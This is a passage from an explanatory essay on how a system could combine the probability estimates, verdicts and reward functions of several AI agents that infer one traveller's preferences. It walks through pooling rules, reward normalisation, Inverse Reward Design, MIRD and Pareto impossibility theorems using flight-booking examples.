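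A system should therefore ask its agents for probabilities when it can. If it can get only verdicts, it can convert them into probabilities, provided it has some idea of how accurate the agents are.

### Whether agents are owed fairness

The impossibility theorems come from the study of courts, committees and electorates, and some of their conditions express fairness among voters. Anonymity gives every voter an equal say, and List and Pettit describe systematicity as treating propositions even-handedly. As with linear pooling, these reasons for the conditions matter little when all the agents serve one principal.

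The objection to a dictatorship is therefore that it wastes information, not that it is unfair. Under the assumptions above, a single agent judges r correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 81% for either voting procedure.

Independence wastes information here, as it does in linear pooling. In the model, each agent derives its verdict on r from its verdicts on p and q, so the votes on p and q contain all the information in the votes on r, and more.

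The case for collective rationality is practical and doesn't depend on fairness. A system that accepts p and q but rejects r can't explain its booking to Ana, and may act on one verdict today and a conflicting one tomorrow. Universal domain also has a practical justification, since the designer can't choose what the agents will report.

There are also practical reasons to keep independence, mainly that it limits manipulation. Agent 3 thinks Ana wouldn't reject the flight, but under premise voting the system concludes that she would. If agent 3 falsely reports that the flight wouldn't tire her, the majority for q disappears and the system adopts agent 3's conclusion. Dietrich and List (2026) prove that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs and never gives an agent such an opportunity must satisfy independence. It must also leave the result unchanged when another agent switches to agreeing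 with it.

Averages fail this second requirement. Suppose three agents estimate Ana's budget at €300, €400 and €500. The average is €400, but the first agent can bring it down to €300, its own estimate, by reporting zero. The median stays at €400 however low that agent goes. For a single number, the median therefore gives agents no reason to exaggerate, and it limits the damage from one wildly wrong estimate. With connected questions, medians can still give inconsistent answers, as the hotel example showed.

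As with probabilities, independence stops whoever writes the questions from changing the result on one question by adding others. Mongin notes that this protection is incomplete, because the choice of language for the propositions can still influence the result.

How much these protections matter depends on the agents' incentives. If the agents are only trying to estimate what Ana wants, none gains by misreporting, and independence reduces accuracy for little benefit. But if an agent earns a reward whenever the system adopts its conclusion, or if an airline has tampered with the agent, the chance to misreport that premise voting gives agent 3 becomes a weakness.

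## Combining reward functions that conflict

An agent may report what it has learned about Ana as a reward function, without any probabilities. Two reward functions can be combined by adding them, but the sum depends on how large each agent's numbers are, and their size is often arbitrary.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example that fits Ana. A traveller says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. Agent 1 infers a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour from her words, and agent 2 infers −9 per dollar and −1 per hour from her bookings. Four flights are on sale.

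| Flight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Agent 1 plus ten times agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −262 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −277 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −584 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −838 |

The average favours the $2 flight. If we multiply agent 2's reward by ten before averaging, the $1 flight wins, although agent 2 still ranks the flights as before. Doubling agent 1's reward instead selects the $6 flight, and multiplying it by five selects the remaining $9 flight.

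We can't tell which scale is right by watching Ana, because an agent's best policy stays the same when its reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024, *Policy Aggregation*). Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't reveal the scale either. The model predicts more consistent choices when the rewards are further apart, but its formula contains only the product of β and the reward. An agent that assumes a β one tenth as large will therefore infer rewards ten times as large from the same choices.

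Adding rewards is closely related to logarithmic pooling. Suppose each agent uses the Boltzmann formula to turn its reward r<sub>i</sub> into a probability π<sub>i</sub>(c) of booking each flight c. If the weights sum to one, then

$$\exp\Big(\beta \sum_i w_i\, r_i(c)\Big) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(c)^{w_i}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithmic pool of the booking probabilities. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes how to use this relationship to combine language models trained on separate objectives without further training. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general equivalence between merging rewards and pooling probabilities. The relationship also explains why the larger reward dominates. Multiplying a reward by ten makes some of the booking probabilities so low that they act almost as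 vetoes.

### Choosing a common scale

The simplest remedy is to rescale each reward so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Both of the rewards above have a range of 64, so the $2 flight still wins. Now suppose the airline also offers a one-hour flight for $30. Nobody would buy it, because the $9 flight is just as fast. But it increases agent 2's range to 253, which shrinks the differences between agent 2's rescaled scores for the other flights. The $6 flight then wins. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range produces the same switch.

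This problem extends beyond those two formulas. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every normalisation that leads to efficient choices without simply obeying one reward can be swayed by irrelevant options and by lying.

Fixing the weight of one feature doesn't help either. Agent 1 estimates that an hour is worth $9 to Ana, and agent 2 estimates about 11 cents. If we measure both rewards in dollars, so that each gives −1 per dollar, their sum favours the $9 flight. If we measure both in hours, so that each gives −1 per hour, the sum favours the $1 flight. In dollars, the agents differ only over how much an hour matters, so agent 1 dominates because it gives hours more weight. In hours, they differ only over how much a dollar matters, so agent 2 dominates because it gives dollars more weight.

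*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each person's list of weights to length one before averaging, and acknowledges that the method requires a common normalisation. For Ana, the method selects the $2 flight if we measure time in hours but the $9 flight if we measure it in minutes.

Engineers face a similar problem when they train a language model on several rewards at once. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward before adding them. An earlier method normalised only the sum, so it could not distinguish an answer that beat its rival on one reward from an answer that beat it on two. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) found that the mean and variance of each reward drift as the model learns, so it measures them once on a fixed set of examples. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares rescaling by the range, which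 the designer must know in advance, with scoring each answer against the others in its batch, and gets similar results from both. For each method, the designer has to choose which examples to use when measuring a reward's spread, and Ana's $30 flight shows that this choice can change the outcome.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equalising the variance because it gives every person, or every moral theory, an equal say. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's agents, and equalising can also destroy information. If one agent has correctly learned that Ana hardly cares which seat she gets, dividing by the range makes her slight preference for the aisle as strong as any other.

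Another option is to limit how much any reward can count. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) compares this with a weighted sum in an example with three agents. One agent, with a quarter of the influence, scores option X 6 points above option Y. The other two share the remaining influence and score Y 1 point above X. In a weighted sum, X wins by 1.5 to 0.75. The capped method converts each difference into the probability that the agent prefers its higher-scoring option. This probability is 0.998 for the first agent and can't exceed one, while it is 0.73 for each of the others. Subtracting one half from each probability and weighting by influence gives X 0.25 × 0.498, or about 0.12, and Y 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, so Y wins. The cap prevents an agent from winning by inflating its scores, but also from conveying that one mistake would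 be far worse for Ana than another.

Pooling probabilities over value hypotheses doesn't avoid the problem, because the system still needs a score for each flight under each hypothesis. The first table of Ana's flights gave the best flight 10 points under every hypothesis, which assumes that getting exactly what she wants is worth the same to Ana whichever hypothesis is true.

### A reward function as evidence

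Instead of adding the reward functions, the system can treat each one as evidence about what Ana really wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer usually adjusts a reward until the robot behaves well in the training environment. The stated reward is therefore good evidence about what the engineer wants there, and may say nothing about other places. Their likelihood for a stated reward r̃, if the true reward is r, is

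$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\, r(\xi) \mid \xi \text{ results from optimising } \tilde r \text{ in training} \,]\big)$$

Here ξ is the robot's path. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to choosing which reward to write down. The stated reward matters only through the behaviour it produces, so multiplying it by ten makes little difference.

In their main example, an engineer trains a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot then encounters lava. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the stated reward is no evidence about lava. A robot that accounts for this can act cautiously by scoring each path under a sample of plausible rewards and choosing the one with the highest worst score. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Similarly, if one of Ana's agents worked out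 its reward from day trips, the system shouldn't trust what that reward implies about overnight flights.

Playing safe has a further problem of scale, because the result depends on where each reward has its zero. With the scores in the flight table, the $2 flight has the best worst case, −47. If we score every flight relative to the $9 flight, that flight gets 0 from both agents and every other flight gets a negative score from agent 1, so the $9 flight wins. If we score them relative to the $1 flight, that one wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour in training, but they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a single formula that covers both averaging and such pessimistic rules.

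The method extends to several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to design a separate reward for each of several environments, then multiplied the likelihoods to infer one common reward. This took 51% less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour's shortfall from the best possible was 70% smaller in new environments. The gain was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. But the conditions were favourable, because participants in the grid-world study saw the path the robot should take and so aimed every reward at the same known target. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumed that errors in the separate rewards were independent, given the true reward.

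### When Bayes' rule goes wrong

Agents that infer Ana's values from different sources may not meet those conditions. Perhaps she said "the shortest" because her manager was listening, and agent 1 took her at her word. Or perhaps she regrets her cheap bookings, and agent 2 assumed that she always chooses what she wants. An agent is misspecified if its model of how behaviour reveals values contains a false assumption like these, and it can then be very confident in a wrong estimate.

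The two earlier estimates of the most Ana would pay are bell curves centred on €200 and €600, each with a standard deviation of €50. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule multiplies them, giving a bell curve centred on €400 with a standard deviation of about €35. The system therefore assigns a 95% probability to the range between €331 and €469, although each agent had given that range a probability of less than half a percent.

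Before rescaling, the product is small everywhere, and its total is about nine million times smaller than if the agents had agreed. This is strong evidence that at least one agent has a false model, but rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes that evidence. A system could check the total first and, if it is implausibly small, treat the models as unreliable instead of combining their results.

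Multiplication rightly favoured hypothesis C, which both agents found fairly plausible. Here both agents find the compromise unlikely, and multiplication selects it only because each agent considers the other's answer even less likely.

More realistic models of human error would help, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that these models can be made perfect. They want the system to become less certain when the reward functions conflict. A linear pool would do this correctly if exactly one agent were right, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues also want to cover cases in which both agents are partly wrong.

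### What the combined distribution should contain

They assume that the system will keep learning about Ana while it acts. So it needs a distribution over rewards that it can use to decide what to do now, which options to keep open and what to ask her. They propose four requirements.

The first allows for errors in individual features. If agent 1 is right about money and agent 2 is right about time, the true reward takes one weight from each, so the distribution should include every such mixture. For Ana's flights, these are the two original rewards, (−1, −9) and (−9, −1), plus (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). With n features there can be 2<sup>n</sup> mixtures.

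The distribution should also include the trade-offs in between. Ana might value an hour at any amount between 11 cents and $9, and each of the four flights is best for some of these values. A system that treats all of these values as possible has a reason to ask her before it books.

The third requirement is that the distribution be informative. If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most of the combined rewards should lead to it too. In the strong version, agreement about one feature is enough. If both agents' rewards would make a household robot use soap, so should every combined reward, even if the agents disagree about everything else. The medium version applies only when both rewards lead to the same behaviour in every respect. The weak version applies only when all the feature-by-feature mixtures of the two rewards also lead to that behaviour.

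Finally, the behaviours favoured by the two agents should appear about equally often, so that a reward can't dominate because its numbers are larger.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the rewards produce instead of mixing the rewards themselves. It generates each reward in the distribution as follows:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
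2. Simulate a set of choices, each of which optimises agent 1's reward with probability b and agent 2's reward otherwise.
3. Infer a single reward that would explain the whole set, as if one person had made all the choices.

For Ana, a draw might produce the $9 flight 40% of the time and the $1 flight 60% of the time, which averages $4.20 and 5.8 hours. The last step finds a reward under which a slightly noisy chooser would have the same averages. If F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are the average features (here cost and time) that result from the two input rewards, every reward that MIRD produces leads to

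$$F = \alpha F_1 + (1 - \alpha) F_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the features, so its value at F lies between its values at F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub>. Following any reward from MIRD is therefore, on average, no worse for Ana than following the worse of the two inputs.

Suppose Ana values an hour at $2. With −1 per dollar and −2 per hour, the four flights score −19, −12, −10 and −11. Apart from the slight noise, a reward from MIRD gives an expected score between −19, for always taking the $1 flight, and −11, for always taking the $9 flight. So it does at least as well as the worse agent, but always falls short of the $6 flight's −10.

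The guarantee applies to a system that follows one reward drawn from the distribution. A system that maximises expected reward over the distribution in effect follows the average of those rewards, which the theorem doesn't cover.

MIRD fails the second requirement on the flights that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use to motivate it, because its rewards hardly ever select the $2 or the $6 flight. To explain someone who alternates between the cheapest and the fastest flight, MIRD must also use a reward that treats spending money and travelling for longer as good, because no other reward that is linear in cost and time ranks both of those flights above the two middle ones. This does no harm while these four flights are the only options, but on another day the system might use that reward to book a $9 flight that takes nine hours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a system that moves to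 a new environment needs the true reward in its distribution, not just one that produces the right behaviour in the old environment.

A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates choices from every feature-by-feature mixture of the two inputs instead of only the inputs themselves. For Ana, it adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), both of which select the $2 flight.

### Seven methods compared

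Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods.

| Method | Strongest version of "informative" it meets | Includes feature-by-feature mixtures | Includes all trade-offs in between | Balances the two behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the two rewards | Medium | No | No | No |
| Treat each as the true reward plus bell-curve noise | None | Yes | Yes | No |
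| Weighted averages of the two rewards | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of all the mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| One mixture chosen at random | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method fully meets every requirement. In Ana's case, weighted averages of the two rewards include every trade-off because there are only two features. With more features, a single weight sets all the trade-offs at once, so it can't combine agent 1's view of cost against time with agent 2's view of comfort.

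They tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. The agent weighs each action's expected reward against a penalty for losing options. This penalty is the average amount by which the action would reduce the reward the agent could still earn under the possible reward functions.

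In one test, the first reward function gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If both high scores are errors, the person wants pasta, and the agent should leave the flour alone. Agents using the four methods that include feature-by-feature mixtures did so. The agent using MIRD made dough, because neither input reward would ever lead to pasta. By the strong version of the third requirement, however, MIRD was right and the other four methods were too cautious.

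The central trade-off is that a method that relies more on what the agents' rewards have in common gives more useful guidance but is more likely to exclude the true reward. MIRD suits agents whose rewards each produce sensible behaviour for some purpose. MIRD-IF is safer when individual weights may be wrong, but if both agents give a feature the same wrong weight, every mixture of their rewards will too.

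An agent that is too cautious can pass up outcomes that every reward function favours. In another test, both reward functions gave cake a positive weight, 1 in one and about 0.1 in the other. The agent made cake under every method except the one that assumes bell-curve noise. That method's distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake, so the agent made none.

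In a test of balance, the reward for toast was 1 and the reward for cake varied between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent should make dough and then wait, since dough is useful for both. When it added the rewards, it always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast, so they handled the difference in scale best. But they sometimes led the agent to do nothing, because the inference step had occasionally given dough a negative reward even though neither input reward function penalized it.

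These tests used one small world with known rules, two input rewards at a time, and no human participants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test whether any of the distributions helps a system ask better questions, although that is the main purpose of including intermediate trade-offs. They also expect MIRD to be slow in realistic settings, since every reward in the distribution requires its own round of inference.

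*MAVRL* (2026) infers one reward directly from several types of feedback, instead of combining separately trained reward models. This avoids having to match the models' scales, but it requires the original feedback and a sound model of how each type reflects the person's values. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to take the best action under each possible reward in proportion to that reward's probability. This would be useful for drafting several itineraries for Ana to choose from, but for a single booking it has the same drawback as drawing an agent at random and letting it choose.

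### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing the agents' reward scales by using only each agent's ranking of the possible policies. They represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape, with coordinates that show how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's rank for an agent is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that the agent scores lower. They measure volume instead of counting policies because a policy can choose actions at random, so there are usually infinitely many policies.

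In Ana's case, a policy is any lottery over the four flights, including one that always picks the same flight. Agent 1 ranks the $2 flight above 33% of these policies, and agent 2 ranks it above 99%. For the $6 flight, the figures are 98% and 18%. The $1 and $9 flights each get 0% from one agent and 100% from the other. Multiplying either agent's reward by ten doesn't change these percentages.

Several voting rules can use these ranks. The Borda rule adds them, which gives 1.32 for the $2 flight, 1.16 for the $6 flight and 1.00 for each of the others. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank from any agent is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every agent ranks above at least 37% of all policies. The proportional veto core lets any group of agents block a share of the policies equal to its share of the agents.

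They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses on behalf of people with rewards of very different scales. Adding the rewards produced a policy that nearly ignored one person. They also measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. When each of five people cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for adding and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. The main drawback is the computation required. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even approximate well the policy that is the favourite of the most agents. The team still solved cases with 243 situations and ten agents in minutes.

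Alamdari and colleagues designed these rules for people who want different things. They contrast this problem with one where every reward is a noisy estimate of a single true reward. Ana's agents face the second problem, so the low Gini index is not a reason to use the rules for her, and giving each agent a veto would protect its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

Independence from scale carries over, because it reflects what an agent can learn from behaviour. The max-quantile rule also makes sense as a hedge. A lottery that books the $2 flight 54% of the time and the $6 flight otherwise ranks above about 68% of policies for both agents, so it is reasonable whichever agent is right. But a lottery makes less sense for one person than for several, because one of its flights always has an expected utility at least as high as the lottery's. The Borda rule also scores a lottery above any single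 flight, giving 1.38 to one that books the $2 flight 70% of the time and the $6 flight otherwise.

Ranking also discards how much better one option is than another, and instead of choosing a scale, we have to choose which policies to count. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by sampling options from a chosen distribution, which extends the veto core to cases with endless options, such as all the statements a language model could write. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. The distribution also determines how much a group can block. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority otherwise, even a small minority can block the insults, because its members prefer nearly everything else the model writes. Similarly, for a system that drafts Ana's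 emails, an agent's ranking of a draft would depend on which other drafts the model tends to produce.

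## From pooled estimates to an action

With one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities, the system can book the flight with the highest expected utility. The pooling rule can affect which flight that is. Suppose a new search finds four flights, including a refundable one that would be tolerable whatever Ana wants. The first three columns of numbers give each flight's utility under each hypothesis, and the rest give its expected utility.

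| Flight | A (cheapest) | B (fastest) | C (balance) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.58 |
| Refundable | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Agent 1 would book the cheap flight and agent 2 the fast one. The system books the refundable flight with the linear pool and the middling one with the logarithmic pool. The multiplicative pool also favours the middling flight, at 0.63.

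All three pools make A and B equally probable, so the cheap and fast flights always get 0.5 and the decision depends only on the probability of C. The middling flight gets 0.3 + 0.7 × P(C), which is more than 0.52 if P(C) is above about 0.31. The linear pool gives C a probability of 0.25, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.40.

### Overriding a ranking that the agents share

Both agents rank the refundable flight above the middling one, by 0.52 to 0.475. The logarithmic pool reverses this ranking, although nobody has given the system any reason to doubt either agent.

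A linear pool can't do this if the agents agree on each flight's utility under each hypothesis. A flight's expected utility under the pool is then the weighted average of its expected utilities for the agents. For any two flights x and y,

$$EU(x) - EU(y) = \sum_i w_i \big(EU_i(x) - EU_i(y)\big)$$

If every agent ranks x above y, every difference on the right is positive, and so is their weighted average.

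Something close to the converse also holds. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, consider rules that give a result for every possible group of agents. They require that if two separate groups both rank one option above another, the combined group does too. They prove that the combined group's result must then be a weighted average of the two groups' results. Unless all the agents' reports lie on one line, each agent also has a fixed weight, whoever else is in the group. The logarithmic pool's result is not a weighted average, since it gives C 0.40 when both agents give it 0.25.

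Whether the override is a mistake depends on what the agents know. If the bookings they have seen are independent evidence, an agent that saw both files would also rank the middling flight first. The agents agree on a different ranking only because neither has seen the other's file. But if they have interpreted one ambiguous message differently, the linear pool is right and the system should book the refundable flight.

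*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives a more extreme example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, meaning none or two. If one in ten balls is white, someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

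Every linear pool gives 10% here, as does an equal-weight logarithmic pool of the two answers. But if each person reports probabilities for all four combinations of draws, the logarithmic pool gives the right answer. Each person has ruled out the combinations in which their own ball was black, so only "both white" remains. The system therefore does better if it pools detailed hypotheses before working out what they imply for the decision.

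The two people could also correct themselves if each heard the other's answer. Both would then realise that there were two white balls, and their new unanimous answer would be right. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges is always enough.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far the agents have disagreed only about what Ana wants, but they may also disagree about facts. Suppose she could take a train instead of flying, and that she cares about only one thing, either cost or speed. The agents report these probabilities.

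| Proposition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana cares only about cost, not speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The train is cheaper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The train is faster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The train suits her if she cares about cost and it is cheaper, or if she cares about speed and it is faster. If the three propositions are independent, agent 1 puts the probability that the train suits her at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agent 2 also gets 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so both recommend the train. But if the system averages the agents' probabilities for each proposition and then combines the averages, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

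The two results differ because the calculation multiplies a probability about Ana by a probability about the train, and the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages. Agent 1 is confident that Ana wants to save money and that the train would save it. Agent 2 rejects both claims. These two disagreements cancel out, so the agents recommend the same thing.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on a preference but not on their reasons for it. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience while leaving it intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

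Mongin extends the argument to cases where the facts are certain, but it is weaker there for a system with one principal. Suppose both agents know that the train is cheaper and slower than flying. Agent 1 scores the saving at +3 for Ana and the long journey at −1. Agent 2 thinks she distrusts cheap tickets and loves long train journeys, so it scores the saving at −1 and the journey at +3. Both give the train a total of +2, for opposite reasons. If agent 2 is right about cheap tickets and agent 1 is right about long journeys, the train's true score is −2. But averaging the agents' scores gives +1 for each feature, so the total is still +2. The disagreement adds risk without lowering the expected score, because the agents no longer multiply their different scores by different probabilities.

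### What the theorems rule out

Under the Pareto principle, a group must respect its members' unanimous preferences. The case for this principle is strongest when everyone agrees on the facts. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about people who choose among lotteries with known probabilities. If each person and the group maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

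The reason is much the same as for the linear pool. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its utility for an option depends only on the individuals' utilities for that option. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two, and the group's must be halfway between its own. The function from individual utilities to group utility therefore preserves midpoints, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

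If Ana's agents agreed about all the facts, Harsanyi's theorem would support adding their reward functions. It wouldn't determine the weights, so the problem of scale remains. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives equal weights from further axioms. The resulting rule averages everyone's probabilities, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled utilities. A pointless $30 flight could upset this rescaling.

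When people disagree about both facts and values, the Pareto principle is much harder to satisfy. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also assume that the group adopts any probabilities its members all share, and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. They prove that a group can meet these conditions only by always adopting the same member's probabilities.

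An example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows where the conflict comes from. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to not fighting. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

Let the group's utility give weight w to the first man and 1 − w to the second. Its utility is 6w − 5 if the first man wins and 1 − 6w if the second wins. When w is between one sixth and five sixths, neither number is positive, so the group can't prefer the duel, whatever probability it gives each man of winning. To respect their unanimous preference, it would have to give one man more than five sixths of the weight.

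Less precise beliefs don't remove the difficulty. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) considers people who find many probability distributions plausible, some more than others. If no distribution is most plausible to everyone, the group must still ignore someone's preferences, even when their most plausible distributions differ only slightly.

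Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken the Pareto principle by applying it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. This exempts the duel, since the men disagree about who would win. If the group is indifferent between two such options whenever all its members are, its utility must be a linear combination of theirs, and so must its probabilities. With equal weights, the duel has an expected utility of −2, so the group calls it off. Gilboa and colleagues cite a similar case from Raiffa's 1968 book on decision analysis, in which all the experts prefer one option but their average probabilities and utilities favour another, which Raiffa thought was the right choice.

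The weaker principle still has a flaw, because whether it applies can depend on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe the train's possible outcomes as "cheaper" and "faster", Ana's agents disagree about their probabilities, so the principle doesn't apply. If we describe the outcome as "the train suits Ana", both agents give it 0.82, so the principle applies. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls such agreement indirectly spurious, because it depends on a shared belief that the agents hold for conflicting reasons. The agents' ranking of the refundable flight above the middling one has the same problem, because it depends only on the probability of C, which both put at 0.25 based on different evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the restricted principle can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information.

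Dietrich therefore applies the principle only when the agents agree about every probability. Dietrich also requires that the group update by Bayes' rule and that small changes in its members' preferences never cause jumps in its own. Together, these conditions lead to a different rule, in which the group averages utilities but pools probabilities logarithmically. Linear pooling fails the Bayes' rule requirement because its result depends on whether the group pools or updates first.

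Ana's system can also avoid Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem by pooling beliefs and values together. It can treat what Ana wants as one more unknown and take a linear pool over every combination of wants and facts. This pool gives the train 0.82, as both agents do. But it also correlates wants with facts, just as linear pooling correlated cheap flights with aisle seats. If the system looks up the fares and finds the train is cheaper, its probability that Ana cares only about cost rises from 0.5 to 0.82, even if agent 1 was right about the fares only because it had access to a fares website.

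### When agreement on an action should count

The Pareto principle is more convincing when the people who agree also bear the consequences. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines two people who would share the profits of an investment. The investment pays back ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One person gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. Both put the chance of success at 9%, slightly less than the 10% needed to break even. Averaging their probabilities gives each event a probability of 0.5, which raises the chance of success to 25% and favours investing.

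If it is their own money, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for letting them decline. Investing on their behalf would be paternalistic, and people may have a right to make their own mistakes. But if they are trustees managing a child's money, their preferences have no weight of their own, and their judgments matter only as information. If the two events are independent, the trustees' opinions about the investment add no information to their opinions about the events, so the group can reasonably overrule their shared conclusion.

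Ana's agents are like the trustees, so their agreement should count only as evidence of what would suit her. For the train, the strength of that evidence depends on where their estimates came from. If the agents have independent and equally strong evidence about each question, that evidence cancels out and 0.5 is correct. If one agent is right about everything and the other is wrong, and we can't tell which is which, 0.82 is correct.

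If the system pools the agents' answers to each question separately, it may have to overrule a conclusion they all share. Nehring proves that for some decisions, every such rule that treats the agents alike will do this in some case. Suppose a trip is possible if at least one of three days has both a free seat and a free hotel room. Three agents answer six questions, whether there is a seat and whether there is a room on each day, and treat them as independent.

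In one case, each agent gives 0.9 to both questions about one day and 0.1 to the other four questions, and each agent favours a different day. Every agent then thinks the trip is possible with probability 0.81. In another case, each agent's two answers of 0.9 fall on different days, so every agent puts the probability at 0.18. Each question can still get one answer of 0.9 and two of 0.1, as in the first case. A rule that uses only the three answers to each question must then treat both cases the same, even though every agent considers the trip likely in the first and unlikely in the second.

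Agreement on an action deserves more weight if the agents would still agree after sharing their reasons. Sometimes the system can test this easily by checking the facts. If the timetable shows that the train is cheaper but slower, agent 1's probability that it suits Ana rises to 0.9 and agent 2's falls to 0.1, so their agreement was spurious. If the train is both cheaper and faster, both agents put the probability at 1, and the system can book it without knowing which of them understands her.

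The agents may also have direct evidence about the action. Perhaps both have seen Ana choose the train on similar trips but don't know why. Their estimates of 0.82 would then contain information missing from their answers to the three questions, and a system that pooled only those answers would lose it.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a further test, which counts agreement only if some shared belief could justify the choice for every agent. The duel fails because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above five sixths to justify the duel for him and below one sixth to justify it for his opponent. The train passes because, if both agents were 90% sure that it was cheaper and 90% sure that it was faster, each would give it a 0.90 chance of suiting Ana. Neither agent believes this, so the test is too lenient for her. It works better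 for trade between people, where the aim is to exclude bets in which at least one side must be mistaken.

If one flight has a higher utility than another under every hypothesis, it ranks higher under any set of probabilities, and therefore under any of these pools. The system needs a pooling rule only when the ranking depends on which hypothesis is true.

### Rules that may decline to act

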